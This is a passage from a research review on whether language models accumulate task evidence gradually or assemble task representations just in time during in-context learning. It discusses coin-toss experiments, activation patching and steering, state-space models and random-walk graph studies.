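Even the content of a belief can depend on how researchers elicit it. Li and colleagues asked models questions and also measured the probability they gave to heads as the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this probability followed the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, while the stated expected count followed it with a slope of only 0.02. When the prompt stated the coin's probability of heads instead of listing tosses, the slope was 0.01 for the next-token probability and 0.99 for the expected count. This model evidently has no single belief about the coin that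 determines all its answers.

Some proprietary models did much better, although in a different prompt format. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a 64-toss record a weight of 67 to 72 and gave a summary a weight of 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both a weight of 58 to 64, though it still reasoned on 5 percent of the prompts. These models' activations were unavailable, so it is unclear whether the models keep a count or just re-read accurately. Either way, language models do not inevitably make large errors in weight.

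### Searching for the count

If a model keeps a cumulative count, the last tosses of a record are an obvious place to look for it. Li and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record, across a band of middle layers. They measured the effect on the probability of the next token. By this measure, even a real 64-toss record is equivalent to only 17 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 in Qwen3.8-27B.

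After copying, the short record had the weight of about 6 tosses in Llama and 2 in Qwen3.8-27B, the same as after a control copy. Adding the average difference between long and short records to the activations did not increase the weight either. The copied activations carried little of the content, at most 5 percent of the difference between the records in Llama and 14 percent in Qwen3.8-27B. This resembles the DeepMind finding that vectors from tokens between answers rarely transfer a task, since the last toss is not a pre-answer token here and more text follows it before the model must respond.

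The researchers also hid early tosses from Llama-3.1-8B after it had processed the whole 64-toss record, so its representations of the later tosses could already have included information from the earlier ones. With the first 48 tosses hidden from everything after the record, the model's answers depended on the record's proportion of heads only 34 percent as strongly as before. The weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, which is 29 percent of its original value. An ordinary 16-toss record had a higher weight, 6.6, so the representations of the last 16 tosses apparently contained no useful total of the previous 48.

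Hiding only the first sixteen tosses changed neither the content nor the weight. Later tosses may already have carried that information, or the model may normally give the oldest tosses little weight. The larger loss with 48 hidden tosses is more informative, because hiding them would not have removed a cumulative total stored at the end of the record.

#### Writing the count down

Models can use a count when it appears in the text. Li and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering the question about the next toss. Sixty-four tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether the prompt contained a record or a summary. When the same models answered directly, 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 with a record and 16 to 107 with a summary.

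The models added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total in 94 to 99 percent of the reasoning texts, depending on the model. They sometimes miscounted, and the final answer then usually followed the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B's answer did so in 179 of the 183 cases where the wrong and right counts would have given different answers.

Reasoning therefore creates a tally that the model can read at later tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes this process in models that count items by first listing them. As the model writes each entry, certain attention heads retrieve the next item from the prompt. The activations at each entry also help determine where the list continues. When researchers copied activations from one entry into the entry just before it, the model could skip an item and continue from there. After a successful skip, the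 next item was also correct in 24 of 24 trials with one model and 20 of 21 with another.

So a model can keep its place in a list and update it at each step, at least while writing the list. This is good evidence that a model keeps a running state as it generates text, but it doesn't show that the model does so when reading examples.

### Steering once and steering throughout

Steering can test whether a belief lasts without evidence to support it. Li and colleagues took the average difference in activations between coin-toss records with 75 percent heads and those with 25 percent. They added this vector once, at the last four or sixteen positions of a sixteen-toss record, in a layer a quarter or half of the way through the model. In the two 8B models, this single addition changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference between records did.

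The researchers then measured how much of the change remained after either sixteen new tosses or a neutral passage about a town library. The ranges in the table cover different layers and, for the new tosses, writes at both four and sixteen positions.

| Model | Written change left after new tosses | Natural difference left after new tosses | Written change left after neutral passage |
|---|---|---|---|
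| Llama-3.1-8B | −5 to 12% | 42% | 156 to 166% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 to 24% | 43% | 100 to 107% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34 to 61% | 29% | 59 to 60% |

In the 8B models, the change survived the neutral passage but mostly disappeared after new tosses, so the new evidence must have removed it, rather than the distance between the altered tokens and the answer. The researchers' explanation is that the vector adds a prediction without the tosses that would support it, so later tokens retrieve no evidence for it when they attend to earlier ones.

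This explanation seems incomplete, because the model also has to look back at the record after the neutral passage, and the written change still affects its answer then. New tosses must therefore alter what later tokens read from the old ones. They may make the model rely more on the layers below the written change, where the activations still represent the original tosses.

The result differs when researchers keep the vector in place at every position, including those of the new tosses and the final answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this persistent steering shifted the log-odds by a constant amount that new evidence did not remove, like the constant steering term in the belief-dynamics model. The one-time write did not behave this way, which suggests that the term describes an influence the experimenter keeps applying rather than a belief the model carries forward.

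Qwen3.8-27B kept the one-time write about as well as, or better than, it kept a natural difference between records. Most of this model's layers have a recurrent state, which could carry the altered information forward without returning to the original tosses. But the model is also from a newer generation than the two 8B models and has more than three times as many parameters. No attention-only model of similar size gave usable results in this test, so there is little basis for confidence that the recurrent layers explain the difference.

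### A tally across many tokens

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the coin's bias anew for each answer, using the tokens they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The experiments are fairly strong evidence against a cumulative count stored at the last few tosses, but weaker evidence against a tally spread across many tokens.

For example, the model might store, at every eighth toss, the number of heads in that group of eight, and add the eight partial counts when it answers. Copying the last four positions would transfer only one of these counts, and hiding 48 tosses would remove six. The model would lose most of its content and weight, as Llama-3.1-8B did, even though it had done part of the counting before the question arrived.

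This possibility makes the difference between tallying and re-reading less sharp. A transformer that looks back reads the activations at the earlier words' positions rather than processing the words again, and those activations may already combine information from several tosses. Similarly, label tokens can gather information from their inputs before the final token reads them.

Direct evidence of a distributed count comes from a simpler task, counting the items in a list. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found three models that responded to edits of their running count. In these models, shifting the count at every item position from the middle layers upward moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item, while editing the final token had little effect. Information about the count therefore builds up across the items in these models and reaches the final token only later.

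The same study reports that activations in a window of tokens at the boundary of a prefix carry the counting state, whereas copying up to four positions did not carry the weight of a coin record. This may be because predicting a coin toss requires only a proportion, not a count. Qwen3.8-27B's stated expected count followed the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.97, yet the model counted the heads correctly in only 7 percent of cases. It could evidently estimate the proportion without an exact count to report.

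The evidence for the re-reading account also includes few measurements of attention itself. Apart from the copying, steering and masking experiments, it consists of the models' answers, and the masking experiment covers only one model. A more direct test would trace which earlier tosses contribute to the answer and check whether the activations at those tosses contain single outcomes or partial totals.

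The account may not extend to richer tasks either. A coin has one unknown number, and every toss has the same meaning. In few-shot tasks, examples can be ambiguous, and a model may need to combine several before it can interpret them. The detailed pattern varied even among coin experiments. Li and colleagues fixed seven predictions, based on the smaller models, before testing three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The general predictions, that the question and the form of the evidence would affect the weight, held in five of six cases, but the more specific predictions held in only three of the eight cases that could be evaluated.

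### Models that must carry information forward

Recurrent models are a useful comparison because they cannot re-read earlier input. *Priming* (2026) describes the fixed-size state of a modern state-space model as a fading memory that inevitably loses information as the sequence grows.

A simple recurrent update illustrates what such a model can do. If e(t) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the model could keep a running average

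b(t) = α·b(t − 1) + (1 − α)·e(t).

Each update requires only the previous average and the new toss. A toss from u steps ago has weight (1 − α)·α^u, so its influence decays exponentially.

This running average would not keep track of how many tosses it has seen. If α is 0.9, sixteen new tosses leave 18.5 percent of the old average and contribute the other 81.5 percent. The evidence weight of any long record would therefore be 16 × 0.185/0.815, or about 3.6 tosses. When Li and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Qwen3-8B, a record was worth only 3 to 7 tosses at every length from 8 to 64. A low weight that does not grow with the record is evidence against an accurate count, but it is compatible with both a running average and re-reading.

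In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) studied when each way of using evidence works best. They trained small, one-layer models to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy observations. A transformer tended to learn nearly equal weights for the observations, while Mamba-2, a state-space model, learned weights that decayed with distance. Each model did better on a task where the kind of weighting it tended to learn was optimal.

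Regret is a model's extra prediction error compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weighting was best, while the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when exponential decay was best. Starting training from a different point largely closed both gaps, so they reflect what the models tend to learn rather than firm limits on what they can compute.

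A running state is a more serious limitation when a task requires one particular earlier item. Arda and colleagues gave each item a key and later asked the model to use the item with a matching key. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the transformer still needed a total head width of only 10 to 24 to perform well, while Mamba-2 needed a rapidly growing width. Attention can select the item after the model sees the requested key, but a recurrent model has to keep all the items separate in its state until then. Re-reading is therefore especially useful for categorisation tasks in which the model looks up the examples that match its query.

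#### Task representations in recurrent and hybrid models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All the models could learn from examples, even when the labels systematically contradicted their usual meanings. The researchers then adapted the function-vector method to recurrent layers by averaging outputs at the final token across prompts with ten demonstrations each.

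The vectors worked in the original Mamba, which has no attention layers, but had little effect in Mamba2. Mamba can use earlier demonstrations only through information it has carried forward, yet a vector from its final token still helps with the task. Finding such a vector at the final token is therefore not evidence that a model assembled it just in time.

On knowledge tasks such as naming capitals, adding the vectors to the hybrids' attention heads improved performance considerably, while adding them to Mamba heads helped only slightly. In Hymba, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, adding them to both kinds of head still worked better than adding them to attention heads alone. The method scores outputs only at the final token, so it could miss a recurrent layer that prepares the examples for attention to read later.

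A hybrid can also do both, keeping a tally in its recurrent part and re-reading the input with attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a mathematical construction for a task in which a model must track whether a running count is odd or even and later retrieve a bit from its input. The recurrent part keeps the odd-or-even state, and attention retrieves the bit. The construction shows that this division is possible, but not how trained hybrids learn from demonstrations.

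The coin results suggest the same. Qwen3.8-27B has many recurrent layers, but it still gave each record the weight of far fewer tosses than the record contained. In the next-token measurements, this weight rose from 2.5 tosses for a record of 8 to 21 for a record of 64, staying at about a third of the true number. The copying experiment is less informative for this model than for a pure transformer, because Li and colleagues copied the residual stream at a few positions without replacing the recurrent state built up over the earlier tosses. The experiment could therefore have missed a count stored in that state.

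### Asking the question before the evidence

A model given the question first could begin working towards the answer as each piece of evidence arrives, whereas a model given the question last has to process the evidence before it has any indication of what the answer will require.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) examines whether asking for a word's last letter before giving the word changes how models represent the word. Across 16 models, putting the question first seemed to make the last letter easier to decode from the word's tokens. But in a control experiment, changing the preceding text from "The" to "In the" had as large an effect. In this simple case, there is no clear sign that the question makes the model prepare the answer while it reads the word.

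Order can matter a great deal with longer inputs. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that models score more than 14 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions when a passage comes before the question and answer options rather than after. When the passage comes last, the option tokens cannot attend to it, but the final token can attend to both the passage and the options. If re-reading at the end were sufficient, this restriction should matter little. The large difference suggests that the final token relies partly on what the model has already computed at the option tokens.

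In that experiment, the options need to come after the passage so that the model can use the passage when it processes them. This fits the layer limit on transformers, because comparing each option with the passage at the option's own tokens leaves less work for the final token. The better order also puts the question after the passage, so the result isn't evidence that knowing the question helps the model update as it reads.

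An early question can also help recurrent models select what to keep in their limited state. In an exploratory test with 200 questions about several documents, *Mixing Matters* (2026) reports that state-space models originally had no advantage for evidence near the beginning. Asking the question both before and after the documents created an advantage of 0.103. Asking it only before them created an advantage of 0.020 and reduced the advantage for evidence near the end from 0.070 to 0.010. An early question may help these models retain early evidence, though repeating the question also reminds them of it just before they answer.

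Moving the question can change how much the evidence affects the answer, even when the question comes after the evidence in both positions. When Li and colleagues moved the next-toss question from the start of the model's reply to the end of the user's message, the weight of a 64-toss record in Qwen3-32B fell from 53 to 30, and the weight of a summary fell from 42 to 23. The new format also included an instruction to answer with a whole number, so the question's position may not explain the entire difference.

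People can favour early or late evidence depending on whether they revise their opinion as they listen or only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) tested whether language models follow the same pattern. Many models diverged from human behaviour, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. We therefore cannot use the human pattern to infer from a model's preference for early or late evidence whether it updated step by step or waited until the end.

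## Evidence that representations build up across a long context

The coin experiments found no cumulative count at the last tosses of a record, but the researchers had to infer the models' beliefs mostly from their answers. With small transformers trained on artificial data, researchers can calculate the correct belief at every token and compare it with the activations there. These comparisons are the strongest evidence that a task representation can build up steadily as a model reads.

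### Small transformers that follow the correct belief

Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Both chains produce the letters A and B, but the switching chain changes letter with probability 0.8 and the staying chain with probability 0.2. Each change of letter multiplies the odds of the switching chain by four, and each repetition divides them by four. To predict the next letter well, a model has to track these odds, because they determine how likely another change is.

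In 2024, Shai, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reported that transformers trained on processes with hidden states represent such beliefs linearly, so a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the probabilities. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, then worked out how the activations should move as the evidence comes in. They define the task vector θ(k) as the average activation late in sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. (Hendel and colleagues' task vectors came from single prompts instead.) With three tasks, the activation at position t should be approximately

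h(t) ≈ μ(t) + β(t,1)·θ(1) + β(t,2)·θ(2) + β(t,3)·θ(3) + ν(current token).

Here μ(t) is the average activation at that position and ν is a contribution from the current token. The weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the model follows Bayes' rule, each weight equals the probability of its task given the sequence so far.

The task vectors sum to zero by construction, so equal weights cancel out and the activation starts at zero, favouring no task. With only two chains, θ(2) is −θ(1), so when the switching chain has probability p, the activation is (2p − 1)·θ(1).

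| Letter read | Correct probability of the switching chain | Expected task component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 θ(1) |
| A | 0.94 | 0.88 θ(1) |
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 θ(1) |
| B | 0.94 | 0.88 θ(1) |
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 θ(1) |

The repeated A moves the activation back towards the middle. A representation that accumulates evidence correctly therefore gets stronger on average but can weaken at individual tokens.

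Yan and colleagues tested the formula on rolls of biased dice, on Markov chains with six states, and on linear regression, where a sequence alternates between inputs and outputs and the model must infer the coefficients that relate them. In most layers and positions, the formula explained nearly all the variation in the activations, but on the Markov chains it explained only 60 and 52 percent in the last two layers. The fitted weights closely followed the exact probabilities as the context grew.

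The model also uses this representation. When the researchers replaced the task component at every position with a randomly chosen mixture of task vectors, the outputs moved towards the predictions for that mixture. On the Markov chains, the KL divergence between the outputs and those predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Assigning the vectors to the wrong tasks left it between 0.14 and 0.20. So in these models the whole sequence contains usable task information, as the gradual-accrual hypothesis predicts.

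Not every kind of data produces such a simple summary. Yan and colleagues also hid the characters of a balanced string of brackets among random symbols, so the model had to match each closing bracket with an opening one that could be far back. At positions that required distant matches, the hidden string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the activations. A running count of open brackets left 58 to 84 percent unexplained, while the full history of brackets left only about 3 percent. The model still accumulated information, but it kept a detailed record of what it had read rather than a belief that settles on one task.

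### Building up without a running tally

*Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) describes a deep tension between Bayesian updating, which revises a belief step by step, and the way transformers use attention. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show how one transformer gets around this tension.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states. When the set contained fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to recognise which chain it was reading. The first layer combines each state with the one before it, and the second layer averages the resulting pair representations, λ, over the sequence:

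φ(n) = (1/n) × [λ(s(0), s(1)) + λ(s(1), s(2)) + … + λ(s(n−1), s(n))].

The final part of the network predicts the next state from this average and the current state. The pair representations must encode the combination of the two states. If λ were the sum of a vector for the first state and a vector for the second, its average would depend on how often each state occurs but not on which states follow which. The sequences ABABAB and AAABBB would have nearly the same average.

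Gibson and colleagues call the average φ(n) a task vector. When they used patching to replace the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another's, the model predicted according to the second chain. Since the current state reaches the output separately, the transferred vector conveys which chain to follow and not just the next state. A further analysis indicated that the vector represents the probabilities of the different chains.

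The same average can be written as an update of the previous one:

φ(n) = [(n − 1)/n] × φ(n − 1) + (1/n) × λ(s(n−1), s(n)).

But this transformer cannot compute it that way. The average is the output of the last attention layer, and no later layer can carry φ(n − 1) to the next position, so each position has to average over all the earlier pairs again. The task representation still improves token by token, consistent with the gradual-accrual hypothesis, but the model recomputes it at every step instead of keeping a running tally. So evidence against a tally, such as the failure to find a count in the coin experiments, is not necessarily evidence against gradual accrual.

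A model can also use a context without recognising a known task. With more than about 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' models first learned to use an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what followed them. This works for chains the model has never seen and doesn't require it to represent which chain is active. The researchers estimate that with up to about 7,000 chains, enough further training brings back the recognition strategy.

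Yan and colleagues found both strategies in a single model, trained on three common tasks and many rare ones. For tasks it had never seen, the model relied on statistics of the context, such as how often each number had come up, and stored them in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. In the dice experiment, removing the task-vector directions eliminated more than the entire benefit of context on the common tasks, but only 12 percent of the benefit on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 4 percent of the benefit on the common tasks and 96 percent on the new ones. So even when the context steadily improves a model's predictions, a fixed set of task vectors may fail to capture most of what the model has learned.

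### Signs of the same process in larger models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the method to text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained a second model on the text. A linear regression on the second model's activations recovered, at each token, a noisier version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight states. It explained about 8 percentage points more of the variation in these probabilities than the same regression on a control model, which had seen the states equally often but couldn't learn how one leads to the next. Much of what the regression recovered may therefore come from recognising the current state in recent text, and a smaller part from learning how the states follow one another.

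Pretrained models can also form such beliefs about data that appear only in the prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes prompts in which a hidden state changes slowly and each visible symbol is a noisy clue to it, so good predictions require combining many symbols. The correct belief could be read linearly from the residual stream, and patching it changed the model's predictions accordingly. The model seemed to use different representations when the hidden state changed quickly and the most recent symbols were enough to make good predictions.

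Yan and colleagues looked for their geometry in 12 pretrained models performing Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation. In all but Gemma-3-4B, activations moved towards the correct task vector as demonstrations accumulated. Yan and colleagues also used the persona statements from Bigelow and colleagues' experiments on belief dynamics. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on the correct persona, out of three, rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements.

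The persona result is weaker evidence for the gradual-accrual hypothesis than the small-model results are. The activations come from a cue at the end of each prompt, just before the model would produce another statement, and both hypotheses predict improvement at that point. Yan and colleagues also did not intervene on the task vectors in pretrained models, so it is unclear whether these models use the geometry.

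### A graph that emerges during a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) reported the best-known case of a large model reorganising its activations as it reads. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid, then gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited on a random walk between neighbours. The prompt didn't include the grid, so the model had to infer from the walk which words were neighbours to predict the next word.

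At each context length, the researchers averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. They measured how well these averages h(i) fit the grid with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i, j) × |h(i) − h(j)|²,

where A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It would also be zero if all words had the same activations, but the words remained distinct, and in a two-dimensional projection they eventually formed a recognisable grid.

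The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. So the representation seems to develop before the behaviour, as one might expect if structure accumulates before the model can use it. The rapid rise in accuracy began later for larger grids. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled circular order, the usual order still dominated the activations and the new order appeared in weaker directions, but the model learned to follow the new order.

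Because this measure averages over 50 tokens, it shows change over long stretches of context, but not whether the representation improves from each token to the next.

#### Inference or copying?

Induction heads are a simpler possible explanation. If "apple" was followed by "car" and "bird" earlier in the walk, a head that looks up earlier occurrences of "apple" can predict valid neighbours without representing the grid. Park and colleagues compared the model with a copier that succeeds once it has seen the current word before. On a 25-word grid, such a copier would be right about 87 percent of the time after 50 tokens. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out instant copying, but induction heads may need several repetitions before they affect the model's predictions much.

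Copying could even produce the geometry. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. An attention head that adds information about the previous word to the current position would therefore mix each word's activations with its neighbours', making the activations of neighbouring words more alike.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by mixing segments of a walk on a 16-word grid with segments of a walk on a 16-word ring. They fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula in which more complex graphs start with lower odds. The fit gave the grid, which has 24 connections, lower initial odds than the ring, which has 16, and they argue that copying would produce no such preference. But two graphs are too few to distinguish a complexity penalty from the effect of any other difference between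 them. For example, words on the grid have more possible successors on average, so a model that copies sees fewer examples of each transition in the same number of tokens.

When the two walks were mixed equally and used the same words, projections of the activations showed the two graphs in separate directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would produce a single blend. The numerical evidence is weaker than the visual evidence. In the ring experiment, the normalised energy went from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, with an uncertainty of 0.076, when it should have fallen as the structure became clearer.

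They also copied the final activation from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other, with both prompts ending in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first graph's neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed that word in the second prompt. But the model could have copied those neighbours from the first prompt, and a late activation may just contain its prediction of the next word. Steering is better evidence for a general signal, because the steering vector is an average difference between many grid and ring contexts. Steering recovered 45 percent of the difference in preference, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels did almost nothing. It was much less effective for connections missing from the prompt.

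Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph operate together. That is plausible, but most of their evidence is also compatible with copying contributing more than inference.

### Which contexts change the geometry

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of context in the same model, Gemma-2-27B. Three of the researchers, Li, Campbell and Lampinen, had also worked on the DeepMind study of just-in-time representations. Hosseini and colleagues treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turns. If x(k) is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is v(k) = x(k + 1) − x(k), and the curvature is the angle between v(k) and v(k + 1). A straighter path may make the next token easier to predict, because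 the model can continue in the same direction.

In ordinary narrative text, the path became straighter in the middle layers, but much less so when the researchers shuffled the words. On random walks over a 36-word grid, the path became straighter and the model's preference for valid neighbours grew stronger as the context lengthened from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The test walks were short and had not appeared earlier in the context. Inserting the exact test walk once near the beginning made almost no difference to straightness.

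A harder version provides better evidence against simple copying. Each of 16 hidden places had four words, and the walk showed one of them at random on each visit. The researchers left some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the context, but the model still favoured these unseen transitions, and the path still straightened. The four words for each place had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods, so the model may have generalised from familiar categories. A lookup that treats similar words as matches could generalise in this way without a full map.

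Few-shot prompts gave a different result. On the capitals task, the path through the question became less straight after the first demonstration and then stayed about the same, while the path through the answer did not change. Only the path through the line break and "A:" between them became steadily straighter with more demonstrations. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the repeated template, which the model can predict without knowing the task. But this stretch also includes the colon before the answer, so the template may not be the whole explanation. In a set of riddles, the path through the answers became less straight with eight examples, even though the path through the list of options became straighter.

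The few-shot result shows that the gradual change seen in walks and ordinary text does not occur at every token of a few-shot prompt. Task information could still build up in some other form, because straightness is only one property of the activations and the researchers did not manipulate it.

#### Growth across hundreds of labelled sentences

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, found more gradual change in a labelled task. Their prompts contained up to 500 sentences, each followed by a score of 0 or 1. To set the scores, the researchers chose a direction in the model's own activations and scored each sentence by which side of the midpoint along that direction it fell on. Some directions accounted for much of the variation between sentences, and others for very little.

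As examples accumulated, the models got better at predicting scores based on the prominent directions, and the final-layer representations of the two classes of sentence became easier to separate. For minor directions, both changes were much weaker. The prompts for minor directions were just as long and had as many scores, so length cannot explain the growing separation. Across eight models, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how separable the two classes were.

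The representations are averages over the tokens of each sentence, so this change is not confined to the token just before a score. The study is therefore some of the better evidence for gradual accrual in a prompt with separate answers. However, it measures how the model represents the inputs, and a clearer separation between sentences is not the same as a rule that would transfer to another prompt. This result resembles Bakalova and colleagues' finding that earlier examples prepare the model's representation of the query.

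The models' answers were most like those of a prototype learner, which keeps one average for each class and assigns a new sentence to the class whose average is closer. Other simple learning rules reached higher accuracy from the same activations, so the models did not make full use of the available information. This similarity to a prototype learner does not show that the models store an average, because attention could recompute it from all the earlier sentences each time, as in the Markov-chain model.

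### Structure that models encode but struggle to use

Lepori and colleagues used random walks to test whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b could apply a representation built up over a long context after that context ended. A representation that the model can apply only while the context continues is of little use. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and an instruction to predict the next word in the reply.

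The models reliably gave a valid next word when continuing the walk but struggled when they had to predict it in a separate reply. The words' activations fitted the graph about equally well in both conditions, or slightly better in the separate-reply condition. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not help.

They then gave models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it on the grid. The models did poorly on most versions. On the 16-word grid, their accuracy was about 40 percent, only a little above the 33 percent a model would get on the one-step rule by picking any neighbour it had seen. Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, above 75 percent for some models, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

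When the words reappeared in the examples of the rule, their activations fitted the graph less well than they had during the walk. Neither hypothesis explains this well. The structure had built up over the walk, but the models neither carried it into the new task nor rebuilt it when the rule required it.

Copying would explain the difference between the first two conditions fairly well. When the model continues a walk, the current token is the last word visited, and an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. In a separate reply, the current token is part of the chat template, so the model first has to find the last word of the walk. The graph in the activations may then be largely a by-product of reading the walk, or it may help with the next step but not be available for other uses.

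### Streams and question-and-answer prompts

A difference in experimental design may reconcile much of this evidence with the DeepMind results. In a random walk, a series of dice rolls or a Markov chain, the next token always depends on the hidden structure, so every token is in effect a pre-answer token. A model that assembles a task representation only when it needs one would therefore assemble it at every token, and the representation would improve as the evidence grows.

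In the antonym prompt, by contrast, the model needs the rule only at the colon before each answer. The two hypotheses can therefore make different predictions about the other tokens, where the DeepMind experiments mostly found no usable representation.

This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies varied only how often the model needs the structure. Hosseini and colleagues used the same model for both formats, but the walks and the few-shot prompts also differed in content. The explanation is probably also incomplete, since Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues found changes throughout sentences even though the scores came only at the end.

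Yan and colleagues' regression task would allow a quick check of whether the task representation is present only when the model needs it. Its sequences alternate between random inputs and the outputs that depend on them, so a model needs the hidden weights after reading an input, to predict the output, but not after reading an output. If so, the task component should be strong at inputs and weak at outputs, even late in the sequence.

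A fuller test would put predictable filler into a stream. Researchers could give a pretrained model two versions of the walk "apple car bird", one unchanged and one with three dots after every word. Once the model has learned the pattern, only the third dot comes before a word that depends on the graph. They would take activations from each position and insert them at the third dot of a prompt about a different graph, so that every vector can directly affect the prediction. The two prompts should end their walks on different words, so that a vector cannot produce the right prediction merely by containing the next word.

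If evidence accrues gradually, vectors from the first two dots should become more effective as the walk continues. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, these vectors should stay weak while vectors from the third dot improve. The experiment could then vary the number of dots unpredictably, so that any dot might come before a word. If the model builds the representation wherever a word might come next, vectors from the earlier dots should now become effective too, even though the graph and the evidence for it are the same.

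## Long, composite and input-dependent tasks

Most of the few-shot tasks so far have single-word answers, so the model needs the rule at only one token per question. With a longer answer, the representation at the colon before the answer might cover all of it or only the beginning. The representation's task scope is how much of the output it can guide when a researcher patches it into a prompt without demonstrations.

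### How far one vector reaches

Li and colleagues at DeepMind tested ten tasks with longer answers and six mixed tasks. Some of the longer tasks repeat a simple one, such as giving the opposites of three words ("fall, everybody, intact" becomes "rise, nobody, broken"). Others apply to a whole list, such as reversing it or moving its first word to the end. In a mixed task, each word needs a different rule. One asks for the opposite of the first word and the company behind the second, so "opponent, iDisk" becomes "ally, Apple".

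The researchers patched in the vector from the pre-answer colon as before, let the model write the whole answer, and scored each part separately. To see how the effect changed across the answer, they used only questions that the model had answered perfectly with eight demonstrations. In many tasks, restored accuracy fell from one part to the next. The drop was steepest in the mixed tasks, where the vector restored the first part well but the later parts hardly at all. When the task was to pick the first, middle and last of five words, the vector restored only the first. Accuracy fell less in repeated tasks and operations on whole lists. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen3, with both task vectors and function vectors.

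The paper's first version said that vectors tend to have small task scopes, whereas the third says only that they sometimes do. The weaker claim fits the results better, since in some tasks a single vector guided several outputs.

Even there, the vector may not explain the whole result. Once the patched model has written "rise", its context contains a worked pair, "fall" and "rise", which can help it continue with opposites even if the vector no longer contributes. In a mixed task, the first answer provides no such help with the second rule. The scoring could also understate the vector's scope. If the patched model writes "ally" and then stops, it scores zero on "Apple" whether or not the vector contained the second rule.

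The vector at the colon seems to contain some information about the rest of the task. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the vectors for one antonym, three antonyms, and an antonym followed by another task were similar but distinguishable. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect the broader task without being enough to make the model perform the later parts.

### A new vector at each boundary

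In the answer "ally, Apple", the comma is the last token before "Apple", so it is a pre-answer token, like the colon before "ally". The just-in-time hypothesis therefore predicts that a representation of the second rule should appear at the comma. The DeepMind team took vectors from these commas in eight-shot prompts and inserted them at the matching commas in prompts without demonstrations.

| Model | Next output correct with the comma's vector | Next output correct with the colon's vector |
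|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.8% | 0.4% |

The comma evidently holds information that the model can use for the next part of the answer. Like the colon's information, it doesn't extend further, since later outputs were correct at most 1.6 percent of the time. The near-zero results with the colon's vector are harder to interpret, because exact matching gives the same score to two possible failures. The vector may contain too little about the second rule, or it may make the model apply the first rule again and try to produce the opposite of "iDisk".

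The accuracy restored at the commas was also lower than for the same simple tasks on their own. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of the second part may combine information at the colon and the comma. Replacing only the comma's vector would then supply only part of it.

#### Filling in a form

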